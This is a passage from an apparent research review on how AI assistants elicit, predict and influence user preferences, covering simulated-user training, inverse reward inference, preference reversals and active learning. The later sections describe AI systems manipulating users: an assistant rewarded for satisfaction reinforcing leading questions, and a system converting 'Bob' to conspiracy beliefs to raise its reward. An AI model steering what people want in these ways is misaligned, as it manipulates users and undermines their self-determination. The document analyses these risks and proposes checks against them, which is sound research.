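Training a model to ask takes thousands of conversations, far more than most researchers can hold with volunteers, so almost all of this work relies on simulated users. A model can overfit to its simulator, as a method compared with CAPE did when it made up things the user had said. STaR-GATE had a milder form of this problem, with its win rate falling from 72% to 65% when Mistral 7B replaced Mixtral as the simulated user, and to at most 62% with Gemma 7B. These models may simply be worse at simulating users, but real users differ from Mixtral much more than either model does.

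Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, because they trained an assistant entirely on simulated users and then gave it to people. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model removed up to 15 details from each description and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. Recovering three of six missing details, for example, earned a reward of 0.5.

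The assistant was Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of these details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it had to write the description without asking, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guessing.

In the second part, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with each version of the assistant. They could see the photograph, wrote their own request, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The team registered its study plan in advance. Similarity is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts or images, where 1 means identical.

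| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the assistant's description and the full one | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The assistant's training with simulated users evidently carried over to real people. The gains roughly doubled with fewer questions, though they were small in absolute terms. Participants' requests already had a median length of 74 words, which left less for questions to uncover. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more each time.

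The simulation did not model patience accurately. One version of the simulated user stopped answering at a random point, whatever the assistant asked, but real participants stopped sooner with the better questioner, perhaps because they felt they had already said what mattered. Training on impatient simulated users also brought no clear benefit, even in tests with other impatient simulated users.

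The study also did not test whether the assistant stops asking at the right time, because it always had another question ready and the participant decided when to stop. When the trained models made that decision with simulated users, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

Other checks against people cover less of the evidence. For PrefDisco, three graduate students judged which preferences were relevant to 20 of the scenarios, and agreed with one another only moderately. The 2025 PrefDisco paper describes no similar check of the simulated users' replies, though Bose and colleagues say a 2026 version includes human evaluation of both the simulation and the automatic judge. For REVOIR, people agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Neither STaR-GATE nor the experiment by Zhang and colleagues has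 been tested with live users.

People who don't yet know what they want may be the hardest to simulate. Participants in the photograph study had the target in front of them throughout, so every question had a right answer. The people who wrote with CollabLLM began with only a rough idea, which is closer to ordinary use, but they had no target that could be used to check whether a question had uncovered an existing preference or suggested a new one. One of them praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of".

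## Predicting what people want without asking them

Even a well-trained questioner takes up the user's time. People make choices all day and answer questions for only a few minutes, so most of the evidence about what they want is in what they do. The tenant, for example, may have sent the landlord 30 friendly emails over the years, and may once have told the assistant that the two play football together. On this view, a good enough model could work out what the user wants from such evidence without taking the time to ask.

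### Treating behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single rule for turning many kinds of behaviour into evidence about what a person wants. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. To interpret the choice, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done. It also needs a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

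P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a household robot is rolling towards a rug and its owner switches it off. If the owner had done nothing, the robot would have carried on across the rug. Say that carrying on is worth −3 to an owner who wants a clean rug and +1 to an owner who doesn't mind, while stopping is worth 0 to both. With β = 1, an owner who wants a clean rug would press the switch 95% of the time, and one who doesn't mind would press it 27% of the time. If the robot was 50% sure beforehand that its owner wants a clean rug, it should now be 78% sure.

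The same method applies to instructions and punishments. "Avoid the rug" corresponds to all the paths that miss the rug. People tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, so a punishment is evidence of how the robot's behavior compares with what its owner had in mind. The form of the feedback is also informative. An owner who lunges for the switch instead of explaining the problem probably thinks something bad is about to happen.

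The weak point is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. If the owner does nothing as the robot crosses the rug, the same calculation leaves only a 6% chance that the owner cares. But if the owner was in another room, doing nothing wasn't a choice, and the robot has become 94% sure that the owner doesn't care without any evidence. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it counts a user's silence as approval when the user has given up and left.

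### Reading preferences from a room

A robot can infer some of what people want before it has seen them act, because they have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) illustrates this with a vase. Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot that followed the instruction literally would break the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five, it would survive 20 crossings only about 1% of the time, so its survival is strong evidence that Alice has been avoiding it.

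For each reward function Alice might have, the algorithm simulates everything she could have done up to now and adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in the room as it is. It then picks the reward function that makes the present room most likely, after accounting for each function's prior probability. The robot pursues a weighted mixture of that reward and Alice's instruction, so it reaches the door without disturbing the vase.

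One could instead penalise the robot for changing anything. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot trained this way immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The robot that simulated the past left the train alone, because the train's position gave no information about Alice. It could also infer tasks: when it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it picked more apples without being told to, although Alice might have wanted it to do something else.

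The method fails when there is no evidence in the room of what Alice wants. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact didn't show that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. All of the tests used small grids, where the robot knew the rules of the world and the researchers had listed the relevant features by hand. Shah and colleagues also found that the inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with instructions to change something. They suggest that the robot could tell Alice when it infers such a conflict and ask her how to resolve it.

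### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

More observation would help with the distant vase, but no amount of it can solve a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The behaviour comes from what the person wants and from their "planner", which is their way of turning wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Both are hidden, so the system has to work them out from the behaviour alone.

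Suppose a tenant always chooses a gentle email over a firm one. Two explanations fit:

- A gentle email is worth 1 to the tenant and a firm one 0, and the tenant picks whichever is worth more.
- A gentle email is worth −1 to the tenant and a firm one 0, and the tenant picks whichever is worth less.

Both predict the same choice every time. In fact, for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. So if the system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

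Preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject absurd ones, hardly helps to rule out a tenant who always picks the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the program for this tenant needs only two more minus signs than the program for a sensible one. Other strange explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. For example, the person might want nothing and just behave this way, or might want exactly what they do at every moment, so that every slip of the tongue is deliberate. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They therefore expect it to be longer, but this part of their case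 is a conjecture.

Critics of the conjecture reply that the same reasoning would also cast doubt on physics, where simplicity seems to help researchers correctly separate laws from starting conditions. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour also includes people's actual desires and biases. The reasonable explanation would then be at least as short as the strange ones, but this does little to solve the problem of the minus signs. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the program for the self-defeating tenant were ten bits longer than the reasonable one, it would be about 1,000 times less probable. But which of the two programs is shorter can depend on the programming language.

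Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people tend to want and how well they pursue it. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. The formula of Jeon and colleagues includes one, because a positive β means that people tend to choose what they want. Language models have probably absorbed many more from human writing, so they may still make sensible guesses despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But the result does mean that even a perfect forecast of someone's behaviour would not, by itself, show which parts of that behaviour are mistakes.

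Asking people what they want also requires an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their preferences, because an answer is itself behaviour. A tenant who says "gentle, please" could in theory want the opposite and always say the wrong thing, so a system that asks has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, and the person can correct a misunderstanding.

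### Predicting values from a few answers

A system can ask a person a few questions and predict their other answers. In *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), one network uses a person's survey answers to estimate a profile of 32 numbers and the uncertainty of each. A second network turns the profile into a small adjustment to the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so that the model answers more as that person would. Like CAPE, VISTA relies on patterns in other people's answers. It picks the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it must predict, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal too little compared with the first.

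The main test used 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, whose answers the researchers had converted into choices between statements such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. VISTA stopped after an average of eight of the 131 questions, achieving 94% of the improvement that all of a person's answers would have brought. A single question achieved 44%. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42% under its own stopping rules.

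These are shares of a small improvement. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of the standard test. The table shows how many unseen answers each method predicted correctly when given all of a person's other answers (about 130).

| Profile used | Profile model alone | Adjusted Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 78.9% | 64.9% |
| The average person's | 72.7% | 63.3% |
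| Somebody else's | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The adjusted language model did worse than always guessing the most common answer, which ignores the individual and would be right about 73% of the time. When a person disagreed with the majority, the model was right only 41% of the time, up from 34% with the average profile. Personal predictions matter most in these cases, because guessing the majority answer already works in the others.

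### Simulating a thousand people

Longer interviews give a model more information about a person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. A language model read each interview and predicted that person's survey answers.

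People usually cite this work for its finding that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own two weeks later (*Conditional Endorsement*, 2026). That result came from the original analysis, which used GPT-4o. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
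|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column makes the famous figure less impressive, because a method that uses no information about the individual already scores 75%. Still, the interviews clearly helped. When the model had only demographic details, its answers matched those of a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and the actual person's 61% of the time. Its answers matched the person's more often than the simulation's once it was given the interview and survey answers. Much of the benefit came from a small amount of material, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview.

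The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. Participants played five games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on the interviews were off by 0.28 on average, no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by only 0.21. The simulated players tended to maximise their earnings more than real people do. Xu and colleagues also caution against treating survey answers as behaviour. An assistant that acts for someone needs to predict what that person would choose as well as how they would answer a survey.

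The rerun used the same participants, so it confirms that the result holds with a newer model but doesn't test whether it holds with new people. After collecting the data, three of the researchers also founded a company that sells this kind of simulation.

How accurate an assistant's predictions need to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier example of an email that nobody could correct, acting without asking made sense only above 95% confidence, and an average accuracy of 73% is far below that. But an average combines near-certain predictions with ones that are little better than chance. A system that could tell them apart might act on the near-certain ones and ask about the rest.

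### What someone would say and what they would want

All these tests compare a prediction with what a person says or does now. Suppose the tenant wants a firm email because the landlord seems to be ignoring the boiler, but the landlord has ordered a new part and the tenant missed the message saying so. A perfect simulation of the tenant would ask for a firm email, even though the tenant would send a thank-you note if they knew about the part.

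Predictions based on behaviour also reflect moods and mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that current methods for learning rewards mix a person's preferences with their biases, beliefs and passing urges. These methods therefore learn something closer to the person's state of mind at the time than to their preferences.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extreme version of the alternative, called coherent extrapolated volition. Someone who wants a diamond might choose box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. They want box A in one sense, but they also want box B in the sense that they would choose it if they knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act where those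 wishes agree. An AI built to serve the moral views of 1700 would have locked in errors that people today would not want, and his proposal would avoid doing the same with the errors of the present.

Researchers could compare Park and colleagues' simulations with 1,052 real people, but nobody can check the extrapolation Yudkowsky proposes, because the wiser humanity it describes doesn't exist. People might also reach different conclusions depending on which facts they learned first. And the system would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it would have to decide which of our traits are values to keep and which are errors to remove.

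A less ambitious approach is to give people information and time, then see what they say. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes something like this in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). People who judge an AI's work could write out their reasoning while a second AI points out flaws they might have missed. Irving wants systems to serve people's considered preferences, which may match their first intuitions. But he would go only "a little ways and then stop", because long chains of reasoning to surprising conclusions are hard to check and likely to contain strange errors. In the tenant's case, going a little way means mentioning the landlord's message and asking again.

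### When a prediction can stand in for a question

Irving also suggests when a system might act without asking. It could start by listing every step it plans to take and waiting for approval, which would be safe but too slow. It could then predict whether the person would endorse each step, and skip asking only when it is "super confident" that they would.

This is a sensible compromise, and it resembles REVOIR's comparison between asking and acting. It depends on whether the system's confidence is justified, and Irving lists the accuracy of such a model among the practical difficulties. The errors would also fall unevenly. If 97% of people who resemble a user would endorse a step and the system acts at that level of confidence, it never asks the other 3%, and people with unusual preferences will repeatedly be in that group.

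### What is lost when the prediction is right

Asking can still matter when a system predicts every answer correctly, even though a value-of-information calculation assigns no value to a question whose answer is certain. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because a prediction is not permission. Asking also tells people what is about to happen, so they can object, change their minds or raise something that nobody had considered.

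Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI system serving someone's preferences, as it understands them, can often do better by taking decisions away from a person who makes mistakes. It can also change the behaviour it learns from. If manipulative adverts make people buy a product, a naive system concludes that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann can describe such interference as pushing people into behaviour that serves their real preferences badly, but they admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

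There are also good arguments for predicting what people want without asking them. People constantly act on each other's unspoken wishes, and a friend who asked permission before every small favour would be exhausting. Someone who has to approve 50 steps will probably stop reading them, so their approval will barely count as consent. When someone can't answer, such as an unconscious patient, a good prediction is better than a stranger's guess. The wish to be consulted can also be treated as another preference, which a good enough model would predict and act on.

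A weakness of that last argument is that the system would be deciding for people when their consent matters. It is safer to let people decide in advance by giving standing permission for a type of action, which takes one question instead of hundreds and which they can withdraw. The tenant might let the assistant confirm the plumber's visits without checking, but still expect to see any message that could affect the lease. Building a model of someone also requires consent. Park and colleagues worked on consent with their university's ethics board for over six months. They told participants that AI models would simulate how they might behave, and promised that for 25 years they would honour requests to remove their data. An assistant that builds a similar model from old emails and conversations has no such permission unless someone asks for it.

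## How questions shape the preferences they measure

The tenant may have no view on how firm the email should be until the assistant asks. If the answer depends on how the assistant words the question, better inference won't help much, because the tenant had no settled preference to infer. Some critics of elicitation think this is common, and psychologists have collected evidence on it for more than fifty years.

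### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students looked at six pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting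 a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, because a price is also a sum of money, and then adjust it down for the odds, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. One student said that choosing and pricing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

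Carelessness can't explain the pattern. Suppose each student has one true ranking of each pair but sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. The observed mix of choices and prices then determines p(1 − p), whatever the error rates are. This number can't exceed 0.25, but the value calculated from the data was 0.295. Even at p = 0.5, the closest possible fit, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the responses.

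In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences in the predicted direction. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows one student who chose the safe bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Such a person can lose points without playing either bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He loses 150 points in each round of this "money pump".

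In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the players who chose the safe bet in one pair put a higher price on the long shot. In a road-safety experiment, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of those answers implied the same choice.

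People can still have preferences despite these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of nearly equal value, and nobody would price $1 above $100. But the students weren't simply indifferent between the bets, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the others. Slovic applies the idea that questions shape preferences mainly to complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs and surgical treatments, and reports that reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A tenant who writes to the landlord every month probably knows what tone to take.

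### Why more answers may not help

Most of the methods for choosing questions treat an answer as a noisy reading of a fixed quantity. Suppose a system starts by giving each of the two bets a 50% chance of being the person's true favourite, and assumes that each answer points to that favourite 70% of the time. If the person chooses the safe bet eight times out of ten, the system calculates a 99.4% probability that they prefer it. If it instead asks the person to price the bets, and eight out of ten answers favour the long shot, it calculates a 99.4% probability that they prefer the long shot. More questions of the same kind would only strengthen each conclusion, because averaging removes random errors but not the effect of the question's format.

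A system could include a question's format in its model of how people answer, and ask about important preferences in more than one way. If the answers disagree, it should remain uncertain, however many it has. It would still have to decide which format to trust for a given decision. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) cites a 2024 finding that the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey. That difference alone doesn't show which preferences an assistant should follow, or whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

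Answering a question can also affect later answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that after people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Uncertainty sampling is likely to pick these cases, since a system can hardly predict an answer the person hasn't decided on.

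### When active learning does worse than random questions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines how well active learning works when its assumptions about people are wrong. Its main example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. The paper cites a study in which people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten daily sessions. Many participants weighed the facts differently from one session to the next. For some repeated pairs, they departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time.

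Keswani and colleagues simulated people who gave each fact a hidden weight and answered up to 50 comparisons. They compared random questions with two active methods. One chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under its current model, and the other chose pairs by information gain. They then violated three assumptions, one at a time.

| Assumption | How the simulated people broke it | What happened |
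|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Their weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons | With five facts per patient, information gain often recovered and overtook random questions. With ten facts and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |
| The right kind of model | They used if-then rules, combinations of facts, or facts hidden from the system | Active methods had little or no advantage when the mismatch was large, and sometimes did worse with if-then rules and few facts |
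| Limited noise | They made errors in their answers, or their weights varied from one question to the next | Information gain still beat random questions despite errors in answers, but varying weights removed most of its advantage |

Active learning handles late changes in preferences badly because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions, whereas random questions continue to cover every feature. If early answers indicate that waiting time doesn't matter, an active learning system is unlikely to ask about it again, so it may be slow to detect when waiting time starts to matter.

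Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but a developer would need to know in advance that early answers are unstable. Their experiment used only simulated people, who changed their minds at a fixed point regardless of what the system asked. It therefore tests how well a system recovers from a change of mind, but does not cover changes caused by the questions. Real people's moral views may instead change gradually or several times.

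### People who are still learning what they like

Chan and colleagues studied a more specific reason for unstable answers, which is that the person hasn't tried the options yet. They used a bandit problem, which resembles a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player divides their time between trying new machines and using the best one so far. In an assistive bandit, the person says which machine they want, and a robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to infer from the person's requests what they have learned.

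A robot that learns from a person's choices can go wrong if it assumes the person already knows what they like. Suppose someone tries one of two lunch places, has a decent meal, and never visits the other. A robot that treats frequent visits as a sign of preference will keep booking the first place, even if the second is better. Chan and colleagues proved that such a robot can keep the pair on the worse option indefinitely. In simulations with four slot machines and 50 rounds, robots that assumed the person already knew the payouts did more harm than good for four of the five types of learner.

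Robots that took into account that people were still learning generally helped those whose strategies were poor. In a version where the robot could either play a machine or let the person choose, the robot first tried the machines so that the person could see what each paid, then watched what the person picked, and finally settled on the machine that seemed best. Robots trained with a person who already knew the payouts skipped the initial demonstration.

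The simulated players who did best alone were not always the easiest for the robot to help. One player stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. This is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, but the robot can infer the last payout exactly from the player's next choice. With the robot's help, this player earned 3.5 fewer payouts than always using the best machine would have, close to the shortfall of 3.2 for the best unaided strategy.

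The robot in these experiments never asks a question, and the people were all simulated, so any lesson about when to ask is an inference. Questions are probably more useful after the person has some experience of the options. For example, the assistant could show the tenant a firm draft and a gentle one before asking which tone to use. Similarly, the sweater shoppers often wanted examples before stating a preference. An immediate reaction to a draft, such as "too harsh", may also be more informative than a general statement made before seeing any drafts.

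But by choosing which options a person tries, the system also affects what they come to like.

### Gaining by changing what people want

Suppose 60% of users want a technical answer about back pain and 40% want a simple one. The assistant is better at simple answers, so it satisfies 95% of the people who want them but only 70% of those who want technical ones, or 80% of users overall. Then it starts asking, "Most people find the simple version clearer. Shall I use that?" Half of the people who wanted a technical answer agree, and come to like simple answers as much as those who wanted them from the start. The assistant now satisfies 87.5% of users, although its explanations haven't improved. If training rewards satisfaction, it will reinforce the leading question, even if no developer intended this.

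Carroll and colleagues analyse this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function is part of the situation, so the system's actions can change it. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one has a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. His total reward is zero after two theories and positive after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he would have objected at the start.

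To avoid this, a developer has to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. The table shows six of them.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
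| The person's at the end | Nothing restrains the system from changing the person, because only the changed person judges the result |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
| One set that the developer considers correct, such as extrapolated preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
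| Every set the person could come to have | The system may find nothing that all of them accept except doing nothing |

Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it will still offer clickbait, because it doesn't account for users later losing trust in its recommendations.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers in the conspiracy theory example could equally describe a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, yet most people would approve of the piano teacher's influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story about the same model can make the influence seem desirable. They measure influence by comparing the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This comparison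 shows that the system changed the preferences, but not whether it should have.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will affect what people want, and propose rules for how they may do it. Their model separates the system's actions from the way the interaction is set up, which includes how it frames options and asks questions. In their words, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". The system should try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

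- It shouldn't worsen conflicts between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should be able to endorse the result when looking back.
- Preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast because of the system.
- The system shouldn't increase factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

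The third limit compares the person's expected preferences at time t with what they would be under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human tutor:

distance(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences with the baseline) ≤ δ

The developer sets δ, the largest shift allowed at any one time, and a limit on the sum of the shifts. Suppose the tenant's preferred firmness, on a scale from 0 to 10, would be 4 without the assistant but is 6 after its questions. The shift of 2 breaks the rule if δ is 1.

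*Constructive Alignment* is a theoretical proposal, and it leaves the scales, the limits and the baseline open. The limits also have to be used together. Once Bob is a believer, he may look back on his conversion with approval, so the second limit alone would permit it, while the one about factual errors should rule it out. On matters of taste, such as the tone of an email, there may be no factual error to detect. Estimating the shift from group averages would also miss changes in opposite directions because they cancel out, which is the weakness of the check that Li and colleagues made after their interviews.

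### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. It proposes that a system serving one person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Preferences then serve as evidence about these standards. For example, when an annotator marks one reply as less harmful than another, the choice reflects a standard of harmlessness more than personal taste.

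Judging an assistant by a standard set before the conversation starts has a clear advantage when preferences are easy to influence, because the system can't improve its score by changing the user's mind. Under this standard, a good assistant doesn't ask leading questions to make its own work easier, however satisfied users later say they are.

But the standards of a role leave a lot open. A good assistant writes the email that the tenant wants, within limits, and no general standard determines whether that email should be firm or gentle. Part of the assistant's job is therefore to ask or predict which the tenant prefers. People also disagree about the standards themselves. When survey participants described how an AI should behave, some wanted it to sound human and others objected. Somebody has to settle such disagreements, probably by asking people questions, which will raise the same problems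 of wording and format.

### Repairing inconsistent answers

Rodemann and colleagues propose a different role for rules, arguing that people agree fairly well on principles of rational choice but are rather bad at following them. One such principle is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. People accept this principle but often break it when there are many options. A system that simply imitates their answers would reproduce these inconsistencies.

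A method from Jansen and colleagues prevents cycles in the ranking that a system builds from a person's answers. After each answer, the system works out every preference that follows from the answers so far, and it never asks about those pairs. If a tenant prefers a friendly email to a firm one and the firm one to a formal one, the system records a preference for the friendly email over the formal one without asking. The method can also save many questions. Ten emails form 45 pairs, but nine answers are enough to rank them if each compares two neighbours in the final order.

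A system that infers some preferences from others can produce a consistent ranking by skipping the questions that could reveal a conflict. Suppose a tenant choosing among three emails would say that the friendly one beats the firm one, the firm one beats the formal one, and the formal one beats the friendly one. The system asks about two of these pairs and infers the third by assuming the answers are consistent, so any of the emails could come first, depending on which pair it skips. The tenant would see no sign that the ranking was arbitrary. A careless early answer can also lead to wrong inferences about pairs the system never asks about.

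This repair also does little about the reversals between choices and prices. Slovic reports an experiment in which only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive preferences. In the other 90%, people valued a bet differently depending on whether they were choosing or naming a price. A person's choices and prices could each be transitive and still rank the bets differently.

A compromise would be to ask some of the redundant questions anyway. If an answer contradicts the ranking, the system can show the person the conflict and let them decide how to resolve it, though this takes an extra question.

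### The case for questions that help people think

People can reach clearer preferences when someone points out a conflict. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who run surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, the questioner should go through the relevant considerations one at a time to help people build a preference they can defend. If people construct their preferences anyway, an assistant that writes a firm email without asking questions first has also framed the choice.

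Because questions can help construct preferences, the questioner's position is harder. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's argument about doctors who leave decisions to their patients. If a doctor's explanations help construct what the patient wants, the patient's consent doesn't relieve the doctor of responsibility. The doctor has to help without dominating, and MacLean offers no simple rule for doing so.

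Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews show how hard it can be to tell whether an interviewer has helped people reconsider their answers or pressured them into changing them. They interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and tried to persuade them to fix their inconsistent answers. Six changed something after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt. The money pump gave the students a good reason to reconsider, but the interviewer also became increasingly directive with anyone who resisted. Some students may therefore have given in without being convinced, and their final answers don't show which ones.

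### Testing for reflection and steering

Developers can get better evidence by varying the questions. Suppose an assistant drafting emails for tenants asks one random group, "Shall I keep it friendly?" and another, "Shall I make your position clear?" If 80% of each group says yes, then 80% of the first group gets a friendly email, but only 20% of the second does. At least 60% of tenants would get a different email depending on which question they were asked, so developers couldn't treat any answer to either question as a considered view. They can also check for effects like this by reversing the order of the options or asking for a rating instead of a choice.

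The developer also needs a group that gets no questions, and should record each person's view before and after the conversation. Several further checks can then help to explain a change:

| Check | Suggests reflection | Suggests steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people any relevant facts the system left out | The new view survives | People return to their earlier view |
| Give the best case for the option they abandoned | They can answer it in their own words | They can't say why they changed |
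| Ask again a week later, without the system and in another format | The answer is much the same | The change has faded |
| See which options people moved towards | The direction fits the reasons they heard | People move towards whatever the system finds easiest or its owner finds most profitable |

None of these checks is enough alone. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob returns to his original view once the system stops influencing him, so asking him again a week later would expose the steering. But someone who had joined a group of fellow believers in the meantime might not change back, so steering can also cause lasting changes. A good reason can also move everyone in the same direction. If the assistant tells its users that their landlords have already ordered the parts, most will probably want gentler emails. In the back-pain example, the warning sign is that people start to prefer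 simple answers, which the assistant is better at giving, without learning anything new about their backs or the explanations.

People can also say in advance what kinds of influence they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, and asking her at that moment which to follow favours the later one. It could have asked at the start what she would want it to do if she changed her mind, such as remind her once and then comply. Her answer would give the assistant a rule that she chose before she was hungry, though it wouldn't prove which request is wiser.

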